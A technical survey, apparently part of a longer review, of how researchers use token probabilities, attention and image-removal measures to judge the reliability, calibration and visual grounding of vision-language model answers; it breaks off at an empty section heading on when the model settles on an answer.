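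Suppose that at the start of a reply, "A" has a probability of 0.02, "B" 0.01 and "The" 0.90. A script that considers only the two letters would report a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or 67%, for A. But the model would begin with either letter only 3% of the time. It would usually begin with "The" and might continue "correct answer is B". Even a reply that starts with "A" may not choose option A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C".

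A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that when written answers and first-token probabilities disagreed, written answers were more robust to changes in the question. When the two disagreed more than 50% of the time, written answers were also less sensitive to the order of the options than first-token probabilities corrected for order effects.

In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose checking the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. This total, the option mass, is 0.03 in the example above. They gave models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3-4B usually answered the multiple-choice question first. In one case it gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a total of about 5 × 10⁻¹².

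Across three Qwen3 models, the rescaled numbers had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, though they still looked like a forecast. The AUROC rose to 0.62 when the team began the models' replies with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

A low option mass is a warning, but the score may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also had the Qwen3 models judge their own answers to trivia questions. The rescaled probability of "True" against "False" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.86, although the two words together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the total probability.

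### The same failure with images

Li and colleagues tested how a related mistake affects vision-language models. Some evaluation scripts add "Let me think step by step." to the prompt but read the letter probabilities before the model has written any reasoning. The table shows accuracy with and without the added sentence.

| Questions | Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
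| ScienceQA, with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.5% | 45.3% |
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 28.5% |
| ScienceQA, with pictures | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.1% | 63.1% |
| MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3% | 99.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the full ScienceQA test fell from 80.8% to 45.5%. When Li and colleagues shuffled the options, the model's letter probabilities favoured the first option 93.5% of the time, whatever that option contained. But when they let the model write out its reasoning and took the answer from the text, accuracy on the questions with pictures recovered to 80.6%. A researcher who relied on the letter probabilities would therefore have badly underestimated the model's ability to answer the questions.

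Rescaling didn't solve the problem, because the extra sentence also changed how the letters ranked by probability. On the questions with pictures, the letters' total probability fell by a factor of 14, to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, so it must have been only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ without the sentence, when the top-ranked letter was the right answer 83.5% of the time. The script may have read a form of the letters that the model rarely writes, as happened with "yes" and "no" on POPE. Whether or not it did, the ranking was informative without the sentence and almost useless with it, even though the total probability was tiny in both cases.

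The effect varied widely. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only three points, and accuracy on MMBench rose. With a shorter cue, "Reasoning:", Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost less than four points on ScienceQA. A researcher can detect the problem by having the model write answers to a sample of the questions and comparing them with the scores.

### Detecting unanswerable questions from the first token

The logits for the first token can be informative even when that token is a word like "The". In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) took LLaVA's logits at the start of the reply, one for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the question was answerable.

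The main test used VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people and their spoken questions about them. Some questions are unanswerable because the picture doesn't show enough. When researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B directly whether a question was answerable, the probabilities of its reply gave an AUROC of 0.755. The classifier reached 0.901 using only the logits for the first token of the model's answer to the original question.

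That seems to show that the model can detect when the image doesn't show the answer, but the team also trained classifiers on the outputs of CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses. The table gives AUROCs for VizWiz and for a set of deceptive questions, such as "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats.

| What the classifier received | Unanswerable questions | Deceptive questions |
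|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image vector | 0.800 | 0.498 |
| CLIP's vector for the question | 0.716 | 0.921 |
| Both CLIP vectors | 0.862 | 0.912 |
| LLaVA's first-token logits | 0.901 | 0.972 |

CLIP alone came close to LLaVA on VizWiz. The image by itself gave 0.800, perhaps because unanswerable questions often come with blurred or badly framed photographs. For deceptive questions, the wording alone gave 0.921, which is more troubling because detecting them should require comparing the question with the picture. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets are probably biased and suggest pairing an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same image.

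First-token logits also helped on other tasks. With training questions from 1,000 images, the classifier raised LLaVA's accuracy from 87.0% to 90.2% on the random split of POPE and from 83.7% to 85.3% on the adversarial split. With questions from only 100 images, it did slightly worse than LLaVA's own answers on the adversarial split. On ImageNet, where the task is to name the main object, a classifier trained on 16 pictures per category raised accuracy from 57.1% to 67.6%. CLIP scored 76.2% without such training, so some visual information seems to be lost or harder to read by the time LLaVA begins its answer.

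### Using the first ten tokens

Zhao and colleagues found that the logits of the second and third tokens were less informative than those of the first. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, argue that this depends on the task, because some errors appear only after several words. If a model writes "There are four circles", for example, the first two tokens don't commit it to a number.

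Their method, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation (MTRE), uses up to ten tokens. A small network reads the logits at each position and estimates the probability *p* that the answer is reliable. MTRE then adds up the log-odds:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

MTRE accepts the answer if the total of the log-odds is at least zero. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the log-odds are 0.41, −0.41 and −1.39, and the total is −1.39. MTRE would accept the answer based on the first token alone, but it rejects the answer based on all three. The sum treats the tokens as independent evidence, which they are not, so the total can overstate how certain the verdict is.

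The table shows the average AUROC of MTRE and of a classifier that uses only the first token, over four open models with about 7 billion parameters. The first four rows are about whether the model's answer was correct.

| Task | First token | MTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Counting overlapping circles | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Counting overlapping triangles | 0.845 | 0.913 |
| Counting where lines cross | 0.888 | 0.896 |
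| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| Recognising deceptive questions | 0.961 | 0.952 |

Extra tokens helped with counting shapes but not with MathVista answers or deceptive questions. They helped more when the model judged its own answer. The AUROC for LLaVA's judgements of its MathVista answers rose from 0.743 to 0.808. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 9.4 points over the first-token classifier, but most of the gains in its main results are smaller.

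Both methods need labelled examples of the task, so they could learn features of a particular benchmark. The counting pictures were simple computer drawings, and these results don't show that a detector trained on circles would recognise counting errors in photographs.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the differences:

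$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 55% of them right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from errors. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5.

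In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B was extremely overconfident on 2,000 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark. Its average confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.443. Its confidences were all so close to 1 that they could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that this may partly come from how it combined token probabilities over short answers. SmolVLM2, a much smaller model with 500 million parameters, had an ECE of 0.228. Mann and colleagues got useful predictions from answer probabilities on the same benchmark, so the failure doesn't apply to every model.

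*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured newer open models with and without written reasoning. The table shows the ECE of the answer's probability.

| Model | Dataset | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.301 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 3 4B | OK-VQA | 0.349 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OK-VQA | 0.199 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | OK-VQA | 0.213 | 0.358 |
| InternVL3-9B | MathVista | 0.047 | 0.200 |

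Reasoning made calibration worse in most of the combinations tested, and self-consistency then usually became the better-calibrated signal. The larger Qwen3-VL model was no better calibrated than the smaller one. The values for a single model also vary between datasets, so anyone using a cutoff such as 0.9 has to set it separately for each task.

### Confident answers without visual evidence

A model can be confident because of what the image shows or because of what it learned from text. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Given the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may fill in "volleyball".

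This language prior is measured by giving the model only the caption and comparing the probability of its most likely word with that of the correct one. If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and the correct word, "soccer", 0.006, the prior is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.006), or 0.99. In all five models tested, accuracy with both the caption and the image was lower when the prior was stronger.

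They also asked four of the models simpler questions about the pictures where their answers had followed the prior. In 64 to 93% of cases, the models correctly said that soccer was being played, and in 74 to 89% they correctly said that the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the prior can override details the models recognised. But "yes" was the right answer to all of these questions. When the right answer was "no", as in "Are the women playing volleyball?", the models were right only 16 to 30% of the time. A general tendency to say "yes" would produce much the same pattern, so it's unclear how often the models had recognised who was playing what.

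*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) samples several answers to questions about pictures that defy common sense. With eight samples instead of one, the chance that at least one was right rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. The paper concludes that the models had the visual evidence but the language prior suppressed it. However, more attempts also help a model that guesses. A model choosing at random between two answers has a 50% chance of being right in one try and a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight. Repeating the test without the picture would show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

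Priors also affect stronger models. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15.1% of counting questions about edited images correctly, and 84.5% of its answers matched the count expected without the edit. The model could assign high probabilities to errors like these because they match its priors.

An average over all questions can hide such overconfidence. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B 13,077 yes/no questions about what two people discussing maps had in common. Showing the model both maps lowered its overall ECE from 0.249 to 0.174, but raised its ECE on questions whose right answer was "no" from 0.235 to 0.403. The overall ECE fell because the ECE on "yes" questions dropped to 0.094. The maps raised the model's average confidence from 0.863 to 0.912 without making it better at telling when the answer was "no".

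Even a perfectly calibrated probability wouldn't show why an answer might be wrong. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, point out that a single confidence score mixes failures to perceive the image with mistakes in reasoning about it. They train models to state separate confidence scores for perception and reasoning. To estimate whether the model perceived the image correctly, they combine the certainty of its token probabilities with how much those probabilities change when they alter the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) likewise looks for answers that are wrong, confident and hardly affected by the image, which a check based on confidence alone would miss.

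## Changes in token probabilities when the image is removed

Researchers test whether a confident answer came from the image or from training by running the same text through the model twice, once with the image and once without it or with a damaged copy, and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. The size of this change is the model's visual dependence at that point in the text. For answers of several words, the second run reuses the words the model wrote in the first, so both runs predict each next word from the same preceding text.

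### Three measures of the change

Suppose a model is asked what colour the traffic light in a photograph is. Removing the photograph raises the probability of "red" from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers that of "green" from 0.9 to 0.1.

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the factor by which the image raises or lowers each token's probability, and averages these logarithms using the probabilities with the image as weights. If *P* stands for the probabilities with the image and *Q* for those without it,

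$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

In the example, this is 0.1·log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.1) = −0.22 + 1.98, or about 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both sets of probabilities with their average, *M*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

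Hellinger distance uses square roots instead of logarithms and measures how little the two sets overlap:

$$d_H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_t \sqrt{P(t)\,Q(t)}}$$

The table shows all three for the example and for a model that is almost certain of "red" without the photograph. Both have the same probabilities with the photograph.

| Measure | "Green" at 0.1 without the photograph | "Green" at 0.0001 without the photograph | Upper limit |
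|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.76 | 7.96 | None |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1 |

KL divergence grows without limit when the image makes likely a token that was nearly impossible without it, so a few tokens can dominate an average. It also depends on the order of the two runs. In the second case, swapping *P* and *Q* gives 2.30 instead of 7.96. The other two measures are symmetric and bounded, but they distinguish less clearly between large changes. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that KL divergence worked better than Jensen-Shannon divergence for choosing which tokens to train on. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses KL divergence, but replaces each value *S* with log(1 + *S*) to reduce extreme values.

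The change in entropy when the image is added measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty, but it can miss a change in the answer. In the first example, entropy is 0.33 nats in both runs, so the difference is zero even though the answer has flipped. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL divergence. Another reason is that the entropy difference can be negative, because an unclear picture may make an overconfident model less certain.

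None of these measures shows whether the answer is correct. The KL divergence is 1.76 whether the light in the photograph is green and the image corrected a wrong guess, or the light is red and the model misread the photograph, dropping a guess that happened to be right.

Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, so Ye and colleagues estimate the divergence from only the token that the model wrote. If *r* is that token's probability without the image divided by its probability with it, the estimate is *r* − 1 − log *r*. In the first example, the estimate is 1.31 when the model writes "green" and 5.80 when it writes "red". The average weighted by the probability of each word equals the true divergence (0.9 × 1.31 + 0.1 × 5.80 = 1.76), but a single estimate can be far off. The estimate is also higher for "red", the word that the image made less likely.

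### Which words depend on the image

Most of the words a model writes hardly depend on the image. Huang and colleagues measured how much each token depended on the image when Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved geometry and other mathematics problems that require a diagram. The number of tokens fell steeply as dependence rose, and the most dependent tokens were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter version of the model. They also had GPT-5 mark the words that nobody could work out without the diagram, and these had higher dependence scores on average than the rest.

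Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, use a measure that also records the direction of the change. If a token has probability *p* with the image and *p*\* with a very noisy copy, its score is

$$d = \frac{p - p^*}{\max(p,\,p^*)}$$

With the probabilities from the traffic light example, "green" would score 0.89 and "red" −0.89. Tokens that score at least 0.25 are image-positive, those below −0.25 are image-negative, and the rest are image-invariant.

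Shen and colleagues applied this to descriptions of 500 photographs written by a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most objects in the descriptions, both real and invented, were image-invariant. About 95% of the invented objects were within three tokens of an image-invariant token, but only about half were that close to an image-positive one. They conclude that these errors come mainly from language habits. The 95% figure is weak evidence for that, because image-invariant tokens are so common. If 70% of tokens were invariant and spread at random, more than 99.9% of all words would have one within three positions.

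An image-invariant word can also name something the model recognised in the image. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes "Nintendo Wii console". The "N" depends on the image, but most of the name follows from the letters before it. The run with the noisy image is also given the "N", so it predicts the rest almost as well. The score therefore measures what the image adds beyond the text already written, and misses any visual information contained in that earlier text.

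Ye and colleagues compared real and invented objects in descriptions of 5,000 photographs and found that the real ones had higher visual dependence on average. This fits the idea that models invent objects from language habits. But the comparison didn't control for word position. Visual dependence often declines over a long description, and invented objects tend to come late.

Visual dependence can also help estimate how reliable an answer is. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, compared hidden states with and without the image on questions that require general knowledge. The image changed the hidden states more when the answer was correct and confident than when it was wrong or uncertain. The paper's method gives more weight to the uncertainty of tokens that depend on the image. It measures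 this dependence by Jensen-Shannon divergence or by attention.

For example, the four words of "The light is green" might have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.3. If "green" accounts for 90% of the answer's total visual dependence, the weighted average is 0.82, which better reflects the doubt about the colour. Hoche and colleagues report that this weighting often improves on existing methods. They use visual dependence only to find the words whose uncertainty matters, not as a sign of reliability.

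### Training on the words that depend on the image

Models often learn to reason by writing several solutions to a problem and receiving a reward for those with the right final answer. The usual training method gives every token in a solution the same credit, including words like "the". Huang and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on the 40% of tokens in each solution that depended most on the image.

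| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 55.0% |
| A random 40% | 54.8% |
| The 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7% |
| The 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1% |

Because random selection didn't help, the gain must come from which tokens were chosen. Selecting tokens by entropy worked less well, possibly because a model can be certain of a number after reading it off the diagram. The number then has low entropy but high visual dependence. Giving more credit to whole solutions with high average dependence raised accuracy a little further, to 57.5%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for training on all tokens.

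Ye and colleagues vary the credit gradually with each token's dependence on the image, reducing it where dependence is low and increasing it where dependence is high, while keeping the total for each solution the same. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7% on their benchmarks, compared with 52.7% when all tokens got equal credit and 54.1% with Huang and colleagues' method. The paper's headline gain of 18.7 points is relative to the model before any of this training, so most of it doesn't come from varying the credit.

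Shen and colleagues got a different result when they trained models to imitate existing image descriptions. They gave extra weight to either image-positive or image-negative tokens in the second half of training. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned an object that was not in the image.

| Model and training data | Equal weights | Emphasis on image-positive tokens | Emphasis on image-negative tokens |
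|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 descriptions | 54.2 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 instructions | 57.0 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 51.0 | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| Bunny-8B | 44.4 | 44.0 | 40.4 |

Emphasising image-negative tokens reduced invented objects in all five cases, although four of the models also mentioned slightly fewer real objects. Emphasising image-positive tokens made models mention more real objects, but its effect on invented ones was mixed. The paper's text says it increases them, but it did so in only two cases.

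In this kind of training, an image-negative token is a word in the reference description to which the model assigns a lower probability when given the clear image. Extra weight on such words may therefore correct the model's misreadings of the image. In the reasoning experiments, the reward for a right answer already discouraged misreadings. High dependence on the image can identify useful tokens for training, but whether increasing it is desirable depends on what else the training rewards.

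### Shares of image and text

Removing the whole image doesn't show how its contribution compares with that of the question. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, offer a way to split the credit. A researcher adds the parts of the input in every possible order, and averages how much each part changes the probability of the answer:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

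Here *n* is the number of parts, *S* runs over all the sets of parts that don't include *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the answer when the model receives only the parts in *S*.

Suppose "green" has a probability of 0.1 with no input, 0.2 with only the image, 0.4 with only the question, and 0.9 with both. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The question adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to the full increase of 0.8, and the question's share is 62.5%.

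Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, apply this to four models with 7 billion parameters. Their method, MM-SHAP, treats each word piece and each image patch (usually 36 per image) as a separate part. There are too many combinations of parts to test, so they sample about twice as many combinations as there are parts. For longer answers, they scale the values for each output token to a common range and average them. They then add up the absolute values separately for the text and the image. The table shows the text's share of the total on 100 questions from the VQA benchmark.

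| Model | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all four models rely mainly on text, but the image can still be important when the text share is 85%. Without the question, a model has nothing to answer, so the question gets a lot of credit even when the image decides between the possible answers. In the invented example, the image raised the probability of "green" from 0.4 to 0.9 and still got less than half the credit. In another test, mPLUG-Owl3 chose the correct caption for all 100 images with a text share of 87%.

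Measured with the same method, the image contributed more to explanations than to answers in all four models, although the difference was only two percentage points for mPLUG-Owl3. An explanation may therefore describe parts of the picture that had little effect on the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank also compared how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. mPLUG-Owl3 scored 0.43, and the other three between −0.07 and 0.22.

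### Image, question and the words already written

As an answer gets longer, the model can also rely on what it has already written. In *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this influence separately from those of the image and the question. They treat all three as causes in a diagram where the image also influences the question, because people ask about what is in the image. To separate the question's effect from the image's, they pair the question with other images.

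All three scores use the probability of the answer so far with neither image nor question, *P*₀, as a reference. If *a*≤ₜ stands for the first *t* tokens of the answer, *v* for the image and *q* for the question, the scores are

$$\mathrm{VCD}_t = \log_2 \frac{P(a_{\le t} \mid v)}{P_0(a_{\le t})}$$

$$\mathrm{QCD}_t = \log_2 \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{v'} P(a_{\le t} \mid v', q)}{P_0(a_{\le t})}$$

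$$\mathrm{PCD}_t = \log_2 \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{v',q'} P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, v', q')}{P_0(a_{\le t})}$$

The visual causal drive (VCD) measures how much the image alone raises the probability of the answer. The question causal drive (QCD) measures how much the question alone raises it, averaged over sampled images *v*′ (usually 20). The prefix causal drive (PCD) uses the probability of only the latest token, given the words before it, averaged over sampled images and questions.

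For both models tested, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, the influence of the question and image was strongest early in the answer, while that of the earlier words grew. This growth comes partly from the PCD formula. The top of the fraction contains one token's probability, and the bottom contains the probability of the whole answer so far, which shrinks with every token. If every token had a probability of 0.5 whatever came before it, the earlier words would have no influence. Yet after ten tokens, *P*₀ would be 0.5¹⁰ and the PCD would be 9 bits, while the other two scores would be zero.

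A more direct test by Xiao and colleagues removes one source of information at a time and rescores the original answer. On 500 questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the tokens of its answers an average probability of 0.717. This fell to 0.654 without the image, 0.438 without the question and 0.032 without the earlier words of the answer. The last drop is unsurprising, since few words are predictable without the beginning of their sentence. Removing the image lowered the average probability for 73% of the answers and left it unchanged or raised it for the rest.

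The team also tested whether the scores can separate answers based on prior knowledge from answers based on the picture. They used VLMBias, Vo and colleagues' collection of altered pictures, such as animals with an extra leg. On 170 answers, the average PCD minus the average VCD separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.767. VCD alone reached 0.747, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so PCD may add nothing.

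The average VCD was −7.8 bits for answers based on prior knowledge and −5.6 bits for answers based on the picture. Even in the second group, the image alone made the answer about 50 times less likely than no input did, probably because a model that receives a picture without a question starts to describe it instead of writing just a number. A negative VCD is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the image.

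A high VCD can mislead too. When asked "Who lives in a pineapple under the sea?", the model correctly answered "SpongeBob SquarePants". All three scores were high, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as support from both image and text. But the question is a line from the cartoon's theme song, and a model could probably answer it without the picture. VCD tests whether the image alone supports the answer, while the KL divergence tests whether removing the image changes the token probabilities when the model still has the question. Here, VCD can be high while the KL divergence is close to zero. Xiao and colleagues themselves caution that a strong visual drive doesn't necessarily mean correct visual understanding.

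### Tracing uncertainty back to image regions

The measures so far treat the image as a whole, except for MM-SHAP, which is slow. Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, find the important regions with a gradient instead. They compute the entropy *H* of the probabilities for the first token of the answer, and then how strongly it would respond to a small change in each visual token *v*ᵢ:

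$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t), \qquad s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial H}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert$$

The scores *s*ᵢ form a heatmap. The method smooths it, selects the strongest regions and gives the model close-ups of them along with the full image. It can repeat this on the close-ups, and it stops when the highlighted area no longer becomes more compact. Unlike attention maps, these maps don't require choosing a layer or a head.

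With close-ups chosen from the entropy gradient, accuracy on V\*, which tests small details, rose from 73.3% to 86.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 47.6% to 67.5% for InternVL3.5-8B. LLaVA-1.6 improved from 57.6% to 73.3%, compared with 61.8% for an earlier method that chose the close-up from attention. But the attention-based method uses only one close-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the maps. On TextVQA, the attention-based method did slightly better than the entropy gradient with both LLaVA models tested. Close-ups didn't help on GQA, whose questions often concern the whole scene, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 61.0% to 59.5%.

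The maps show where a small change would affect the model's uncertainty, but not which answer a region supports. With two possible answers, entropy depends only on the margin between them, so the map ranks the patches exactly as a gradient of the margin would. The exception is when the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Entropy is then at its maximum and every gradient is zero, so the map is blank even though any relevant detail could change the answer. With more than two answers, the two kinds of map can differ.

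### What to use in place of the image

All measures that involve removing the image depend on what replaces it. Leaving the image out without a replacement can change the token probabilities for reasons unrelated to its content. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.9 and "red" 0.1 with the photograph. Without it, the model gives "I" 0.98, as the start of "I can't see an image", "green" 0.018 and "red" 0.002. Green is still nine times as likely as red, but the KL divergence is 3.91, more than twice the value for the complete reversal in the first example. Rescaling the probabilities of the two colours to add up to 1 would reduce the divergence to zero.

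Deleting the visual tokens also moves the question to an earlier position in the input, which can change the probabilities by itself. Ye and colleagues avoid this by leaving the tokens in place and blocking attention to them, though the result is still an unfamiliar input. They interpret the KL divergence as the information the image adds, but this is exact only if the blocked run gives the average of the model's predictions over all possible images, which ordinary training does not ensure.

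Huang and colleagues black out each patch with a probability of one half, which worked best in their training experiments. The masked copy can still contain most of the evidence. An object that covers ten patches disappears completely in only about one in a thousand copies, and Lan and colleagues found that models do well on POPE with far less of the image. A low score may therefore mean that half the image was enough, not that the model ignored the image. The noise that Shen and colleagues use removes more, but leaves faint traces so that the model still receives some visual information.

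Replacing the image with an unrelated photograph gives the model a normal input, but the new photograph can also affect the token probabilities. If the original shows a green light and the replacement shows a red one, the change in probabilities combines the effects of removing the green light and adding the red one.

Xiao and colleagues checked how much the choice of reference affects their scores. Scores computed with a black image as the reference, instead of no image, correlated with the originals at 0.99 or higher. With an unrelated image, the correlations were 0.97 for the question score and 0.98 for the prefix score. They give no figure for the visual score. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so a different reference could still raise or lower all the scores by several bits.

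For a question about one detail in a photograph, the best replacement is often a copy with that detail edited, such as a green light recoloured red. If the probabilities change but "green" is still the most likely answer, the model detected something about the edit but still answered incorrectly.

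## Attention and probabilities during written reasoning

Many current models write a chain of reasoning, often hundreds of tokens long, before they answer. The model computes new attention weights and probabilities for every token, so a researcher can plot both over the length of the text. The plots show how long the model keeps attending to the image and how early its probabilities settle on an answer. They can also be used to check the reasoning, because a model can write "let me look at the figure again" without taking in anything new from the figure.

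### Attention to the image over time

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tracked attention in eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on four benchmarks, including mathematics and logic problems with pictures. Averaged over all heads and layers, the image's share of attention peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell steadily, while the share going to the model's own earlier words kept rising.

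An average could hide a few heads that keep attending to the image. Sammani and Deligiannis therefore also measured the highest attention to the image from any head in any layer at each token, as an upper bound. This bound also fell for every model and benchmark. It was higher in larger models, and the middle layers attended to the image most.

Part of the decline is arithmetic. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of visual tokens stays fixed while text tokens accumulate, and all of them share the same softmax. Suppose a head always gives every token equal weight, and the input has 500 visual tokens and 100 question tokens. The image's share of attention falls from 83% to 50% after 400 tokens of reasoning.

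Dilution probably explains only part of the decline. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (Jian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that attention to the image fell to 20 to 30% of its initial level after about 300 tokens. In the example above, dilution from 300 extra tokens would only reduce it to 67%.

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the same shift from image to text in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. They also looked for a similar shift in what reasoning models write. They divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark every part that questioned what the model had seen ("Let me double-check the image") or how it had reasoned. Doubts about the reasoning peaked midway, while doubts about the image became steadily rarer. When they covered decisive details with a mosaic, the models expressed more doubts of both kinds but still tended to answer.

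### Where in the image the attention goes

A falling share of attention to the image doesn't show whether the remaining attention is on the right part of it. In *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,450 TextVQA questions with boxes marking the relevant text. They divided the average attention per visual token inside the box by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 4 means that tokens in the box get, on average, four times as much attention as visual tokens overall. Extra text lowers both averages by the same factor, so dilution doesn't affect the ratio.

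Across the seven models, prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave a lower ratio and lower accuracy than prompting for a direct answer. Telling the models to concentrate on the relevant region raised both. Peng and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so their result shows that the instruction changes how the model first reads the image. It doesn't establish their conclusion that attention scatters during reasoning.

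*Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, compares the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL with the Thinking versions, which write long reasoning by default. The Thinking versions attended more to the image but less precisely to the relevant objects. The lower precision fits the lower ratios under step-by-step prompts. The higher total attention is also compatible with a decline over the course of a single text, because it is a difference between models.

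The two studies disagree about how attention relates to correctness. Peng and colleagues found higher ratios for right answers than for wrong ones in every model. In the thesis, the amount of attention on the image separated right from wrong answers, but the precision of that attention did not. The thesis used computer-drawn scenes and driving questions, where the evidence may be more spread out than a word on a sign.

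### Visual dependence over time

Jian and colleagues also measured how much the next-token probabilities depended on the image. After a given number of tokens, they computed the Hellinger distance between the probabilities with and without the visual tokens. On MMMU's exam questions, this distance fell sharply over the text, as attention did. Both signals were lower in OpenVLThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to reason, than in Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself.

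A conclusion can depend on the image even when measured dependence is low late in the text, because the measure misses visual information that the model has already written down. For example, after writing "the bar for 2019 reaches 40 and the bar for 2020 reaches 55", a model can add "so the difference is 15" without the chart.

### When the model settles on an answer

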